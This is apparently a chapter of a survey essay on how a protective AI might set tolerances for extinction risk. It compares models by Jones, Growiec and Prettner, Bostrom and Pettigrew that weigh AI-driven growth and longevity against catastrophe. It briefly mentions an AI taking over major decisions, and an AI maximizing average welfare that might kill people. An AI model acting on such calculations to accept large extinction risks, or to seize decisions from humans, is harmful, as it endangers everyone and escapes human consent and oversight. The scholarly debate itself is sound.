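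Extinction doesn't quite fit this model, in which disasters can strike repeatedly and people carry on with less. There, other dangers usually make it more valuable to prevent any one of them, because people are poorer and each further loss hurts more. A second extinction risk makes it less valuable to prevent the first, since there is less point in surviving a virus if an asteroid will kill everyone anyway. But efforts to prevent them still compete for money, which is a reason to give one body an overview of all the dangers instead of giving each agency a separate limit. A protective AI would be well placed to have that overview. When projects are few and small compared with the economy, judging them one at a time works well enough, so the AI could still decide on the laboratory's air filters without considering earthquakes.

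### Adding up what people would pay

Broome's deeper objection is that the sum of people's payments doesn't measure whether a change is good. Traditional cost-benefit analysis adds up what the winners would pay for a change, subtracts what the losers would need in compensation, and approves the change if the result is positive. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass this test. Economists tried requiring the change to pass and its reversal to fail, but in 1955 Terence Gorman showed that the revised test can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. An AI that followed such a test literally could, in an unlucky case, keep cycling through the same rules.

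Defenders sometimes say that a positive total means the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Broome replies that this isn't always true, because paying the compensation would change prices. Even when it is true, compensation that nobody pays doesn't help the losers.

A defender could answer that the contradictions arise only when a change is large enough to alter prices or incomes across the economy. Building a containment wall at one laboratory won't do that, but spending 8 percent of GDP on safety would.

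Broome allows weighing costs against benefits, and he thinks willingness to pay is useful evidence of how much people value their lives. The AI could therefore keep a stopping rule, but it would have to compare how much good each option does for different people instead of adding up what they would pay. Economists adopted the sum of payments partly to avoid such comparisons, but Broome thinks they are unavoidable whenever a project helps some people and harms others.

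Even a perfect measure of each person's wellbeing might not capture everything that would be bad about extinction. Broome acknowledges that his method may have this gap, because it deliberately sets aside any value the human species has apart from the people in it.

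## Calculating how much risk to accept for growth and longer lives

A protective AI can use a price on lives to decide how much to spend on safety. It would also have to decide how much extra risk to accept from a dangerous technology that promised something people wanted. Three recent models calculate an answer for the most extreme case, an AI that could make everyone far richer or longer-lived, or could kill them all. Depending on the assumptions, the highest acceptable chance of extinction ranges from zero to anything short of certainty.

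### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at rate *g* for as long as people use it, but has probability *δ* each year of killing everyone. If they use it for *T* years, their consumption grows from *c*<sub>0</sub> to *c*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>, and their chance of surviving is *e*<sup>−*δT*</sup>. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once, after which the survivors' consumption stays constant forever.

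Write *u*(*c*) for the utility of a year of life at consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. Running the AI for one more year risks losing *u*(*c*) with probability *δ*. It also raises consumption by *gc*, and each extra dollar adds *u*′(*c*) to utility. People should stop when the expected loss equals the gain, which happens when *δu*(*c*) = *gcu*′(*c*), or

*u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* ÷ *δ*.

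The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. People should therefore use the AI until this value equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Population size cancels out because a larger population has proportionally more to gain and more to lose.

An American consumes about $40,000 a year, and Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six years of consumption. If the AI delivers 10 percent growth at a risk of 1 percent a year, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, so people should run it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the ratio is only 5, and they should never switch the AI on because a year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption.

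As people get richer, each further dollar adds less to their welfare, so they will give up more dollars for another year of life. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly this marginal utility diminishes. With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with a coefficient of 3, a quarter as much.

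| Risk aversion | Consumption when people should stop | Years of use | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

This table assumes a risk of 1 percent a year. Jones made up both annual risks to show how the rule works, and small changes in them greatly change the total risk accepted. With a coefficient of 1, that total falls from 33 percent to about 10 percent if the annual risk rises to 1.5 percent, and to zero if it rises to about 1.7 percent.

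A safer AI can lead people to accept more risk in total. If the annual risk of extinction were only 0.1 percent, people with a coefficient of 1 should use the AI for 940 years. Over that time, they would run a 61 percent chance of extinction and multiply their consumption by a number with 41 digits. Anyone's welfare seems unlikely to keep rising steadily through so many doublings of consumption.

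With a coefficient above 1, utility has a ceiling. If the coefficient is 2 and *c* is a multiple of today's average American consumption, the utility function that fits Jones's value of life is 7 − 1/*c*. The average American has a utility of 6, and infinite wealth could raise it only to 7. In a second model, the whole extinction risk comes at the moment people switch the AI on. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would bring about half of that gain anyway, so even immediate infinite wealth justifies no more than a 7 percent risk of extinction, or 2.6 percent if the coefficient is 3. With a coefficient of 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

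### When the benefit is a longer life

An AI that speeds up research might also cure cancer and heart disease. Suppose it raises growth to 10 percent and also cuts everyone's yearly risk of death from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable one-off risk of extinction then rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent with a coefficient of 2, and from 1.9 percent to 26.5 percent with a coefficient of 3.

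Most of this tolerance for risk comes from the extra years of life. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, which makes an expected 100 years of life count as 50 and an expected 200 count as 67. A 75 percent chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so the longer lives alone justify a 25 percent risk of extinction. Jones describes longer lives as "in the same units" as the extinction risk. A third car adds little to the welfare of someone who has two, but in this model, apart from discounting, a person's 150th year is as good as her 50th.

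Caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the existential risk people accept, depending on what the AI offers. If it brings only wealth, a lower discount rate makes people accept less risk, because they have a longer future to lose. If it also halves mortality, Jones finds that a low enough discount rate justifies a risk above 90 percent, because future generations would live longer too.

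In his simplest example, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so twice as many are alive at any time. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction for that. Someone who cares more about whether future generations exist than about how long each person lives would refuse.

### Why a similar model gives much smaller numbers

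Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They expect growth of perhaps 20 to 30 percent a year, but only if the AI takes over the major decisions, because human decision-makers would slow everything down. If its goals conflict with human survival, everyone dies at once. Without a takeover, people avoid this risk and the economy grows at 1.75 percent a year.

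They then calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction that a planner acting for humanity would accept. The table gives their results for 30 percent growth and a discount rate of 3 percent a year. Its last two columns, which are back-calculated, show why the results differ so much from Jones's.

| Risk aversion | Highest risk accepted | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Risk accepted if that value were 6 |
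|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Jones chose his utility function to match what people pay to avoid dying. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed for survival, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an American, that would put the minimum at less than a dollar a year. With a coefficient of 2, people that far above the minimum already have almost the highest utility possible, so further growth would add very little to it and justify hardly any risk.

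Jones's method has the opposite problem. With a coefficient of 2, his utility function reaches zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Much of the world's population lives on less than that, and the function absurdly implies that they would be better off dead. Both models use a single curve to describe how much people value money and how much they value being alive, and neither curve describes both well.

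The smaller numbers could still be closer to the truth. The compensation a worker accepts for risking her own life doesn't account for whatever else would be bad about extinction, so a planner might reasonably value a year of life at far more than six years of consumption. But that would be a reason to choose a higher value deliberately, and 47,000 is only a by-product of where the zero point lies. Growiec and Prettner themselves caution that the coefficient also describes how people spread their consumption over time, and nobody knows whether it is any guide to humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

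They prefer a coefficient above 1, which matches most estimates based on individual behavior. They include lower values partly because the decision might fall to a few political leaders or company bosses who are unusually willing to take risks. With a coefficient of 0.7, 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable.

The discount rate has an even stranger effect when the danger comes later. With 30 percent growth, a 3 percent discount rate and a coefficient of 1.5, the planner would accept *certain* extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At that discount rate, a year of life 196 years from now counts about 1/350 as much as a year today. With a discount rate of 0.2 percent, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came more than 3,500 years after the takeover.

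### Counting only the people alive today

A person-affecting view holds that outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how much risk such a view would allow. He compares launching a superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically. (Whether one patient's choice can stand for everyone's is another matter.)

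He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would cure aging and keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If the AI added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the cut-off would be one-third.

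By the same arithmetic, the virus laboratory seems well worth the risk. If its cure added one month to everyone's remaining 40 years, the laboratory would raise life expectancy even with a 0.2 percent chance of extinction, which is about 2,000 times a limit of one in a million.

People may care less about years in the distant future, and Bostrom's later models allow for this with a discount rate, usually 3 percent. They may also get less from each additional year, so that ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Bostrom represents this with a coefficient of 0.26, based on studies of how people value longer and shorter lives. It is much lower than the coefficients in the other two models because it describes diminishing returns to years of life instead of money. Applying his assumptions to the choice between launching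 now and never launching gives these cut-offs:

| Assumptions | Highest risk that leaves people better off |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counted equally | 97% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% |
| With diminishing returns to years as well | 35% |
| The same, but life after the launch is twice as good | 61% |

Bostrom says in his conclusions that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, he added that the simple model shows only that, on the stated assumptions, a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97 percent, not that a risk that high is acceptable.

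### Waiting until the risk falls

People usually have a third option, which is to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Jones leaves this out of his model but acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling.

Bostrom calculates how long to wait. Suppose people die at a rate *m*<sub>0</sub> before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> after it, and safety research makes the launch risk decline at a rate *r*. Without discounting, life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

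(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

At that point, another week of safety research would save no more expected years of life than people would lose by dying before the launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7 years | 10% |
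| 50% | 4 years | 3% |

Waiting isn't worth the deaths in the meantime if safety research makes very slow progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. An AI with a 30 percent chance of killing everyone could therefore be worth launching in one case and not in another, even for people with exactly the same values. A tolerance level should therefore take into account what waiting could achieve.

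Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after a finished system exists, because researchers could then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as developers moving to less careful countries or a temporary ban becoming permanent.

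Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives should wait far longer before launching a superintelligent system. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of using such a system against the protection it would give from other existential threats. Ordinary deaths don't count against waiting in this approach, but the background risk from those other threats does. Suppose the background risk is one in 1,000 a year and a successful launch would remove it. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, humanity is most likely to survive if people wait about 64 years, when the launch risk is 2 percent. If only the life expectancy of people alive today counts, they should launch after 9 years, at a risk of 32 percent.

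### Rich and poor, old and young

These averages don't show the conflicts between people. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and should accept more risk for it. In his first model, with a coefficient of 2 and an annual risk of 2 percent, someone with an average American's consumption should refuse to use the AI at all. Someone with half that consumption values a year of life at only two and a half years of consumption, so she should use the AI for more than five years and accept a total risk of about 10 percent. Someone with twice the average consumption should refuse even if the annual risk is only 1 percent.

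Bostrom also concludes that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year. A sick person with an expected five years left does best with an immediate launch. A young person with 60 years left does best with a launch in about 15 years, when the risk is 23 percent, but by then the sick person would almost certainly be dead.

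A protective AI can't give each person the launch date they want. It could use an average, but many people think benefits to the worst off should count for more, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this would favor an earlier launch, since people who are sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and often can't wait.

However, it is debatable who counts as worst off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The young would then have the stronger claim, because an early launch could deprive them of a normal lifespan, which the old have already had. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks it seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful AI could cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would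 give up at most one month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

Concern for relatives can also affect whether people prefer to wait or hurry. A grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want to hurry for hers. Bostrom guesses that these concerns roughly cancel out.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe could also represent the expected share of the population that dies. One online critic pointed out that, in the simple model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than killing 97 percent of people for certain, provided the survivors live 1,400 years in both cases. Killing 97 percent of people is plainly monstrous, but the critic argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the 97 percent risk of killing everyone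 is worse, because the survivors of the certain killing could rebuild.

Bostrom replied that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. Random killing would also lead to extremely unequal outcomes, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. The second deal might therefore be wrong for reasons that don't apply to the first, but this doesn't answer the point about rebuilding, which the model leaves out because it counts only people alive now. Jones's models have the same gap. He acknowledges that they treat a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and says that many people's instinct that extinction is worse could justify accepting less risk.

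Other critics objected to counting only existing people, noting that existing people themselves care about the future of humanity. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He also argued that governments put far more weight on their current citizens than on all possible future people. His critics pointed out that governments still plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years.

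Even modest concern for future people greatly changes the result. One reader tested this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example where the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, they would wait about 22 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would be 16 percent instead of 32 percent.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom mostly measures well-being and ignores what people want. Häggström predicts that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but researchers could easily run one. If he is right, someone who launched the AI for people's own good would be overriding their wishes. He also complains that Bostrom does not discuss consent, and thinks that a solid majority of the world's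 population should agree before the launch.

He accuses Bostrom of presenting reckless conclusions as the results of one perspective so that Bostrom can disown them. That seems partly unfair, since the paper's subtitle mentions "Existing People" and its text explains the restriction. But the paper ends with practical advice to move quickly toward advanced AI, and a policymaker could easily remember that advice without the assumptions behind it.

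Some readers objected that superintelligence isn't the only route to longer lives. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer AI if people became confident that other medical advances would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, because most people would then live to see that AI. But he doesn't estimate how likely such advances are, so we can't tell from his main results how much the possibility should change the decision. Others worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Bostrom counts a failed launch as the loss of all future years, so including these outcomes would lower the acceptable risk.

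### What experts can supply

Some inputs to these models are matters of fact, such as how fast an AI would make the economy grow, how likely it is to kill everyone, how many deaths it would prevent and how quickly safety research is advancing. These numbers are mostly guesses now, but experts can improve them.

How quickly marginal utility diminishes is partly a matter of fact, since economists can estimate from people's behavior how much less they value a second car than a first, or an extra decade of life than earlier ones. But the studies cover ordinary incomes and lifespans, so applying them to infinite wealth or a 1,400-year life is a guess. Someone must also decide whose attitude the AI should follow. People may also care about avoiding bad outcomes for reasons unrelated to diminishing marginal utility.

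Other inputs are entirely value judgments. Economists can measure how impatient people are, but that doesn't show that a death in 200 years matters less than a death today. Better forecasts can't show whether possible future people count, or whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Growiec and Prettner add the choice of whether to maximize total welfare, average welfare or the welfare of the worst-off person. They warn that an AI told to maximize the average might have a reason to keep the population small, even by killing people.

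Sometimes the facts make a disagreement about values irrelevant. In Jones's first model, if the annual risk is 2 percent, people with an average American's consumption should refuse to use the AI whether their coefficient is 1, 2 or 3. If better evidence lowered the estimate to 1 percent, the three coefficients would give three answers, and someone would have to tell the protective AI which coefficient to use.

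## Choosing between expected value and risk aversion

A protective AI that knows how good and how likely each outcome would be still needs a rule for combining the two. The growth and longevity models use expected value, multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding up the results. Some philosophers think people may instead give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. In some cases this favors extinction, even though it sounds like a way to keep humanity alive.

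### When future generations count in full

Suppose humanity's future would hold 10<sup>17</sup> lives, the figure Kent used in discussing the risk from colliders. If the AI values each of those lives as much as a life today and maximizes expected value, reducing the probability of extinction by one in ten million is worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive.

On these terms, the virus laboratory would probably never open. Suppose its cure is certain to save 10,000 lives. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the AI can accept at most a one in 800,000 chance that the work causes extinction. If future people count too, the limit falls to one in ten trillion.

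Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts Bostrom's argument, from his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste," that people who want to maximize total welfare, and are neutral about risk, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four." In 2013 he calculated, from what he considered conservative assumptions, that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would do as much good as saving a hundred million lives. Estimates like these underlie Maxipok, his rule of thumb to maximize the chance of an okay outcome. An AI that maximized expected value would accept more existential risk for a large enough benefit, whereas one that followed Maxipok literally never would. But with 10<sup>17</sup> lives at stake, the AI maximizing expected value would still accept almost any sacrifice by people alive today for a tiny cut in risk.

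The calculation depends on how long humanity would survive afterward. If the risk of extinction stayed at one in 1,000 a year forever, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, long enough for a hundred billion lives at ten billion per century. The one in ten million cut would then be worth 10,000 lives instead of ten billion. So people who are sure the world will stay dangerous have less reason to sacrifice for any single reduction in risk. But they have to be very sure, because even a 1 percent chance that the danger will nearly vanish makes the same cut worth a hundred million lives.

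### Double or nothing

The same AI could also be very reckless. Suppose a new technology has a 51 percent chance of doubling the value of humanity's future, perhaps by letting twice as many people live equally good lives, and a 49 percent chance of causing extinction. Using it multiplies the expected value of the future by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so the AI should use it. If humanity survives and another such technology appears, the AI should use that one too.

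| Bets taken | Chance that humanity survives | Value of the future if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 6 in 10<sup>30</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 7.2 |

There is no best time to stop, because one more bet always raises the expected value. But an AI that never stopped would be certain to cause extinction.

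More generally, an AI that maximizes expected value would accept any risk of extinction below 1 − 1/*m* in order to multiply the value of the future by *m*. For a tenfold improvement it would accept anything up to 90 percent. Such an AI has no single tolerance level. It would close a laboratory over a risk of one in a trillion and then stake everything on something close to a coin toss. (Maxipok rules out all of these bets, since an okay future that becomes twice as good is still just okay.)

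A defender of expected value can reply that matter and energy are limited, so nobody could keep doubling the future. This is a reason not to worry about the hundredth bet, but the AI could still be offered the first. Another reply is that value has a ceiling. If the best possible future were only three times as good as the one humanity can already expect, the AI would take the first bet and refuse the second, because a 51 percent chance of 3 is worse than a certain 2. But extra centuries of happy life would then add less and less value as the future approached the ceiling. This would weaken the case for enormous sacrifices today, which depends on those centuries counting in full.

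### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Lara Buchak, a philosopher at Princeton, has developed the best-known alternative, called risk-weighted expected utility. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) explains it with a choice between a dull, secure job, which has a utility of 4, and a start-up. The start-up has a 20 percent chance of failing (utility 1), a 50 percent chance of modest success (4), a 29 percent chance of great success (6) and a 1 percent chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly higher than the job's.

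The same total can be built up in steps. The start-up guarantees a utility of at least 1. It offers an 80 percent chance of at least 3 more, a 30 percent chance of another 2 on top of that, and a 1 percent chance of a final 1. Under expected utility theory, people must weight each of these gains by its probability. Buchak lets them pass the probability through a risk function *r* first. If the outcomes run from worst to best with utilities *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>, *u*<sub>3</sub> and so on, and *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the probability of doing at least as well as outcome *k*, then

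REU = *u*<sub>1</sub> + *r*(*p*<sub>2</sub>)(*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>) + *r*(*p*<sub>3</sub>)(*u*<sub>3</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub>) + …

An impossible gain must get a weight of 0, a certain gain must get a weight of 1, and a more likely gain can't get less weight than a less likely one. Within these limits, people may choose their own function. Someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² gives the start-up a score of 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10 and keeps the job. Someone with *r*(*p*) = √*p*, who is drawn to long shots, gives it 4.88 and quits. Buchak considers both rational.

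This kind of caution differs from diminishing marginal utility, which the growth models describe with a coefficient. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a birdwatcher named Sheila who enjoys her two-hundredth new species as much as her first. She is sure to see 49 new species at one nature reserve, while at another she has a 50 percent chance of seeing 100 and a 50 percent chance of seeing none. The gamble averages 50 species, yet taking the 49 seems sensible. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the gamble is worth only 25 species to her.

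Some common preferences don't fit expected utility theory, however quickly the value of extra money diminishes. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes an example that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × *u*($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × *u*($5 million), and the second implies that it is smaller. Buchak's theory allows both preferences. For instance, if utility is the square root of the number of millions and *r*(*p*) = *p*², the certain $1 million has a value of 1 and the gamble 0.99, while the 10 percent chance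 of $5 million has a value of 0.022 and the 11 percent chance of $1 million 0.012.

### Choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown

If many attitudes to risk are rational, someone choosing for others has to decide which one to use. Buchak considers an acquaintance whose shoulder pain is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but would make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would help a pulled muscle a little and do nothing for a spasm. People could reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks that anyone choosing for the acquaintance without knowing their attitude to risk should choose ice.

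Buchak's principle is to use a person's own attitude to risk when we know it, and otherwise to choose as the most risk-avoidant reasonable person would. The word "reasonable" excludes extremes. A woman who never leaves home because she might have a car accident may be consistent, but she gives too little weight to everything that could go well. According to Mogensen, Buchak later suggested that caring about the worse half of outcomes five times as much as the better half is near the limit of what is reasonable. Buchak also applies the principle to future generations. Nobody knows the risk attitudes of people who will live centuries from now, so she thinks decisions that mainly affect them, such as those about climate change, should be very cautious.

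The five-to-one ratio makes it possible to estimate what this would mean for a protective AI. If the risk function is a power of *p*, the ratio corresponds to a power of about 2.6. The table shows the highest chance of extinction the AI would accept for each of three benefits, assuming 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, no other dangers, and no outcome worse than extinction.

| Benefit | Expected value | *r*(*p*) = *p*² | *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2.6</sup> |
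|---|---|---|---|
| A cure that saves 10,000 lives | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 20 trillion | 1 in 26 trillion |
| A future 1 percent better | 1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| A future twice as good | 50% | 29% | 23% |

Switching from expected value to nearly the most cautious attitude Buchak would allow makes the limit for the cure only 2.6 times stricter, whereas counting future people made it more than ten million times stricter. With risk functions as smooth as these, the limit depends much more on who counts than on the attitude to risk. A different function could give rare disasters far more weight and still satisfy the five-to-one ratio, because that ratio covers only the two halves.

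Risk weighting does not stop the AI from taking double-or-nothing bets either. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², it would refuse a 51 percent chance of doubling the future's value but accept every such bet with a chance above 71 percent. Humanity would have about a 6 percent chance of surviving ten bets at 75 percent.

Pettigrew thinks Buchak's default is too strict. Taken literally, it would forbid taking a gamble on an acquaintance's behalf even if the chance that the acquaintance would object were one in a million. He points out that governments may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people think the danger outweighs the benefit. He would instead average the attitudes to risk that the affected people probably have, giving the more cautious attitudes extra weight only when the choice might harm someone.

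Pettigrew gives the example of a party of eight hikers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. If the leader falls there, everyone falls. She knows five of them would go on and three would turn back, but she has no time to consult them. He thinks she should turn back, even though most of them would go on.

Buchak is still developing the principle. In a July 2026 conference talk, she argued that making a risky choice for another person is closely tied to distributing benefits and burdens across people (Buchak 2026). From this she derived the outline of a principle for taking risks for others, whether or not their attitudes to risk are known, and proposed several ways to complete it.

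### How caution can favor extinction

A tyranny that kept billions of people in misery for a million years would be worse than extinction, and extinction would rule it out. Suppose a miserable future has a utility of −1, extinction 0 and a happy future 1, and the AI must choose between two policies.

| Policy | Miserable future | Extinction | Happy future | Expected value | Score with *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
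|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 90% | 6% | 0.02 | −0.075 |
| B | 8% | 80% | 12% | 0.04 | −0.139 |

Policy B has the higher expected value, but policy A scores higher under Buchak's rule: −1 + 0.96² + 0.06² = −0.075, compared with −1 + 0.92² + 0.12² = −0.139 for policy B. A risk-averse AI should therefore choose A, although A makes extinction more likely. For policy A, the rule raises the weight of the miserable future from 4 to 7.8 percent and cuts the weight of the happy one from 6 percent to less than 0.4 percent. Certain extinction would score 0, higher than either policy.

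Pettigrew makes the same argument with four possible futures. He measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy life.

| Future | Probability if nobody intervenes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Middling | about 99% | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10<sup>4</sup> |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10<sup>19</sup> |

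He imagines a donor choosing between two charities. One lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other painlessly raises it by the same amount. The other three futures gain or lose the corresponding probability in proportion to how likely they already were. In expected value, the reduction is worth about a billion years of extraordinarily happy life, while saving a hundred young children is worth about 7,000 ordinary years.

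With *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>1.5</sup>, the ranking reverses, and the best choice is the charity that makes extinction more likely. The miserable future is a hundred times less likely than the happy one but gets nearly five times its weight. This degree of risk aversion isn't extreme. If Sheila had it, she would value her 50 percent chance of seeing 100 new birds about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

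Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the current probability of extinction, but it is more sensitive to other assumptions. Lowering the exponent from 1.5 to 1.4 makes preventing extinction the better choice again. The same happens if the happy future is made three times as good, perhaps because of its art and science, while the miserable one gets no worse. With an exponent of 1.6, even making the happy future eight times as good wouldn't reverse the result.

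Pettigrew then argues that the conclusion might apply to everyone. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, so if donors ought to respect those attitudes, even a risk-neutral donor should choose cautiously for them. Pettigrew doesn't urge anyone to act on this. He expects many readers to conclude instead that longtermists are wrong about what makes a future good, or wrong to judge actions only by their outcomes, and he doesn't say which conclusion is right.

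Pettigrew's argument is a reason not to give a protective AI one limit for all existential risks. Extinction and permanent misery both count toward such a limit, so an AI could reduce the total by replacing a small risk of misery with a slightly smaller risk of extinction. A risk-averse AI that accepted his numbers would need a very strict limit on the risk of misery and would have no reason to limit the risk of extinction.

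### Replies to Pettigrew

The most practical reply is that there are better ways to avoid a miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, recommend working directly against threats such as permanent totalitarianism. Suppose the AI starts from policy B and turns half the chance of misery into a chance of happiness, making the probabilities 4, 80 and 16 percent. The risk-weighted score rises to −0.053, which is better than policy A's, and the expected value triples to 0.12. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that any realistic attempt to hasten extinction would probably be violent and could leave behind a damaged world where long-lasting misery was more likely. They leave open whether earlier extinction would be better if nobody could reduce the misery directly.

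They also doubt that the hiker example supports Pettigrew's weighting. A simpler explanation is that the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. That would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon doesn't know how cautious the patient generally is. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation, because the patient might well be risk averse.

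Kowalczyk and Venkatesh ask why anyone's attitude to risk should bind other people. If that attitude is only a personal view about how to pursue one's goals, and not part of what is good for that person, others have little reason to adopt it. They make a possible exception for legal proxies and elected representatives. A protective AI acting for humanity might fall under that exception, so the objection is weaker for it than for a private donor.

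Future people raise a harder problem, because a decision can affect which attitudes they have. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who could have a child now or a different child in ten years. The first would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. She should wait by the cautious child's standards and take the gamble by the risk-loving child's, so whichever child she has, she will have made the wrong choice by that child's standards. A protective AI could face the same problem on a vast scale if growing up under strict protection changed people's attitudes to risk.

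Their last example concerns risk weighting itself. Two planets, ours and a neighbor, will both become utopias (70 percent) or both become dystopias (30 percent). A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², letting both civilizations continue scores −4, which is worse than having neither. Humanity can end itself now, or wait and have a 50 percent chance of learning how to prevent civilization on the other planet as well. Ending now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting might remove a gamble that scores below an empty planet. This happens because the new middle outcome, two empty planets, takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. An AI that followed the rule could therefore turn down a chance to wait for a useful ability, even if waiting had no other drawback.

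### People who may never exist

If the AI closes the virus laboratory, some people will take different jobs, meet different partners and have children at different times. After a few generations, almost no one alive would have been born if the laboratory had stayed open. Mogensen argues that in such cases, respect for other people's attitudes to risk gives no usable guidance.

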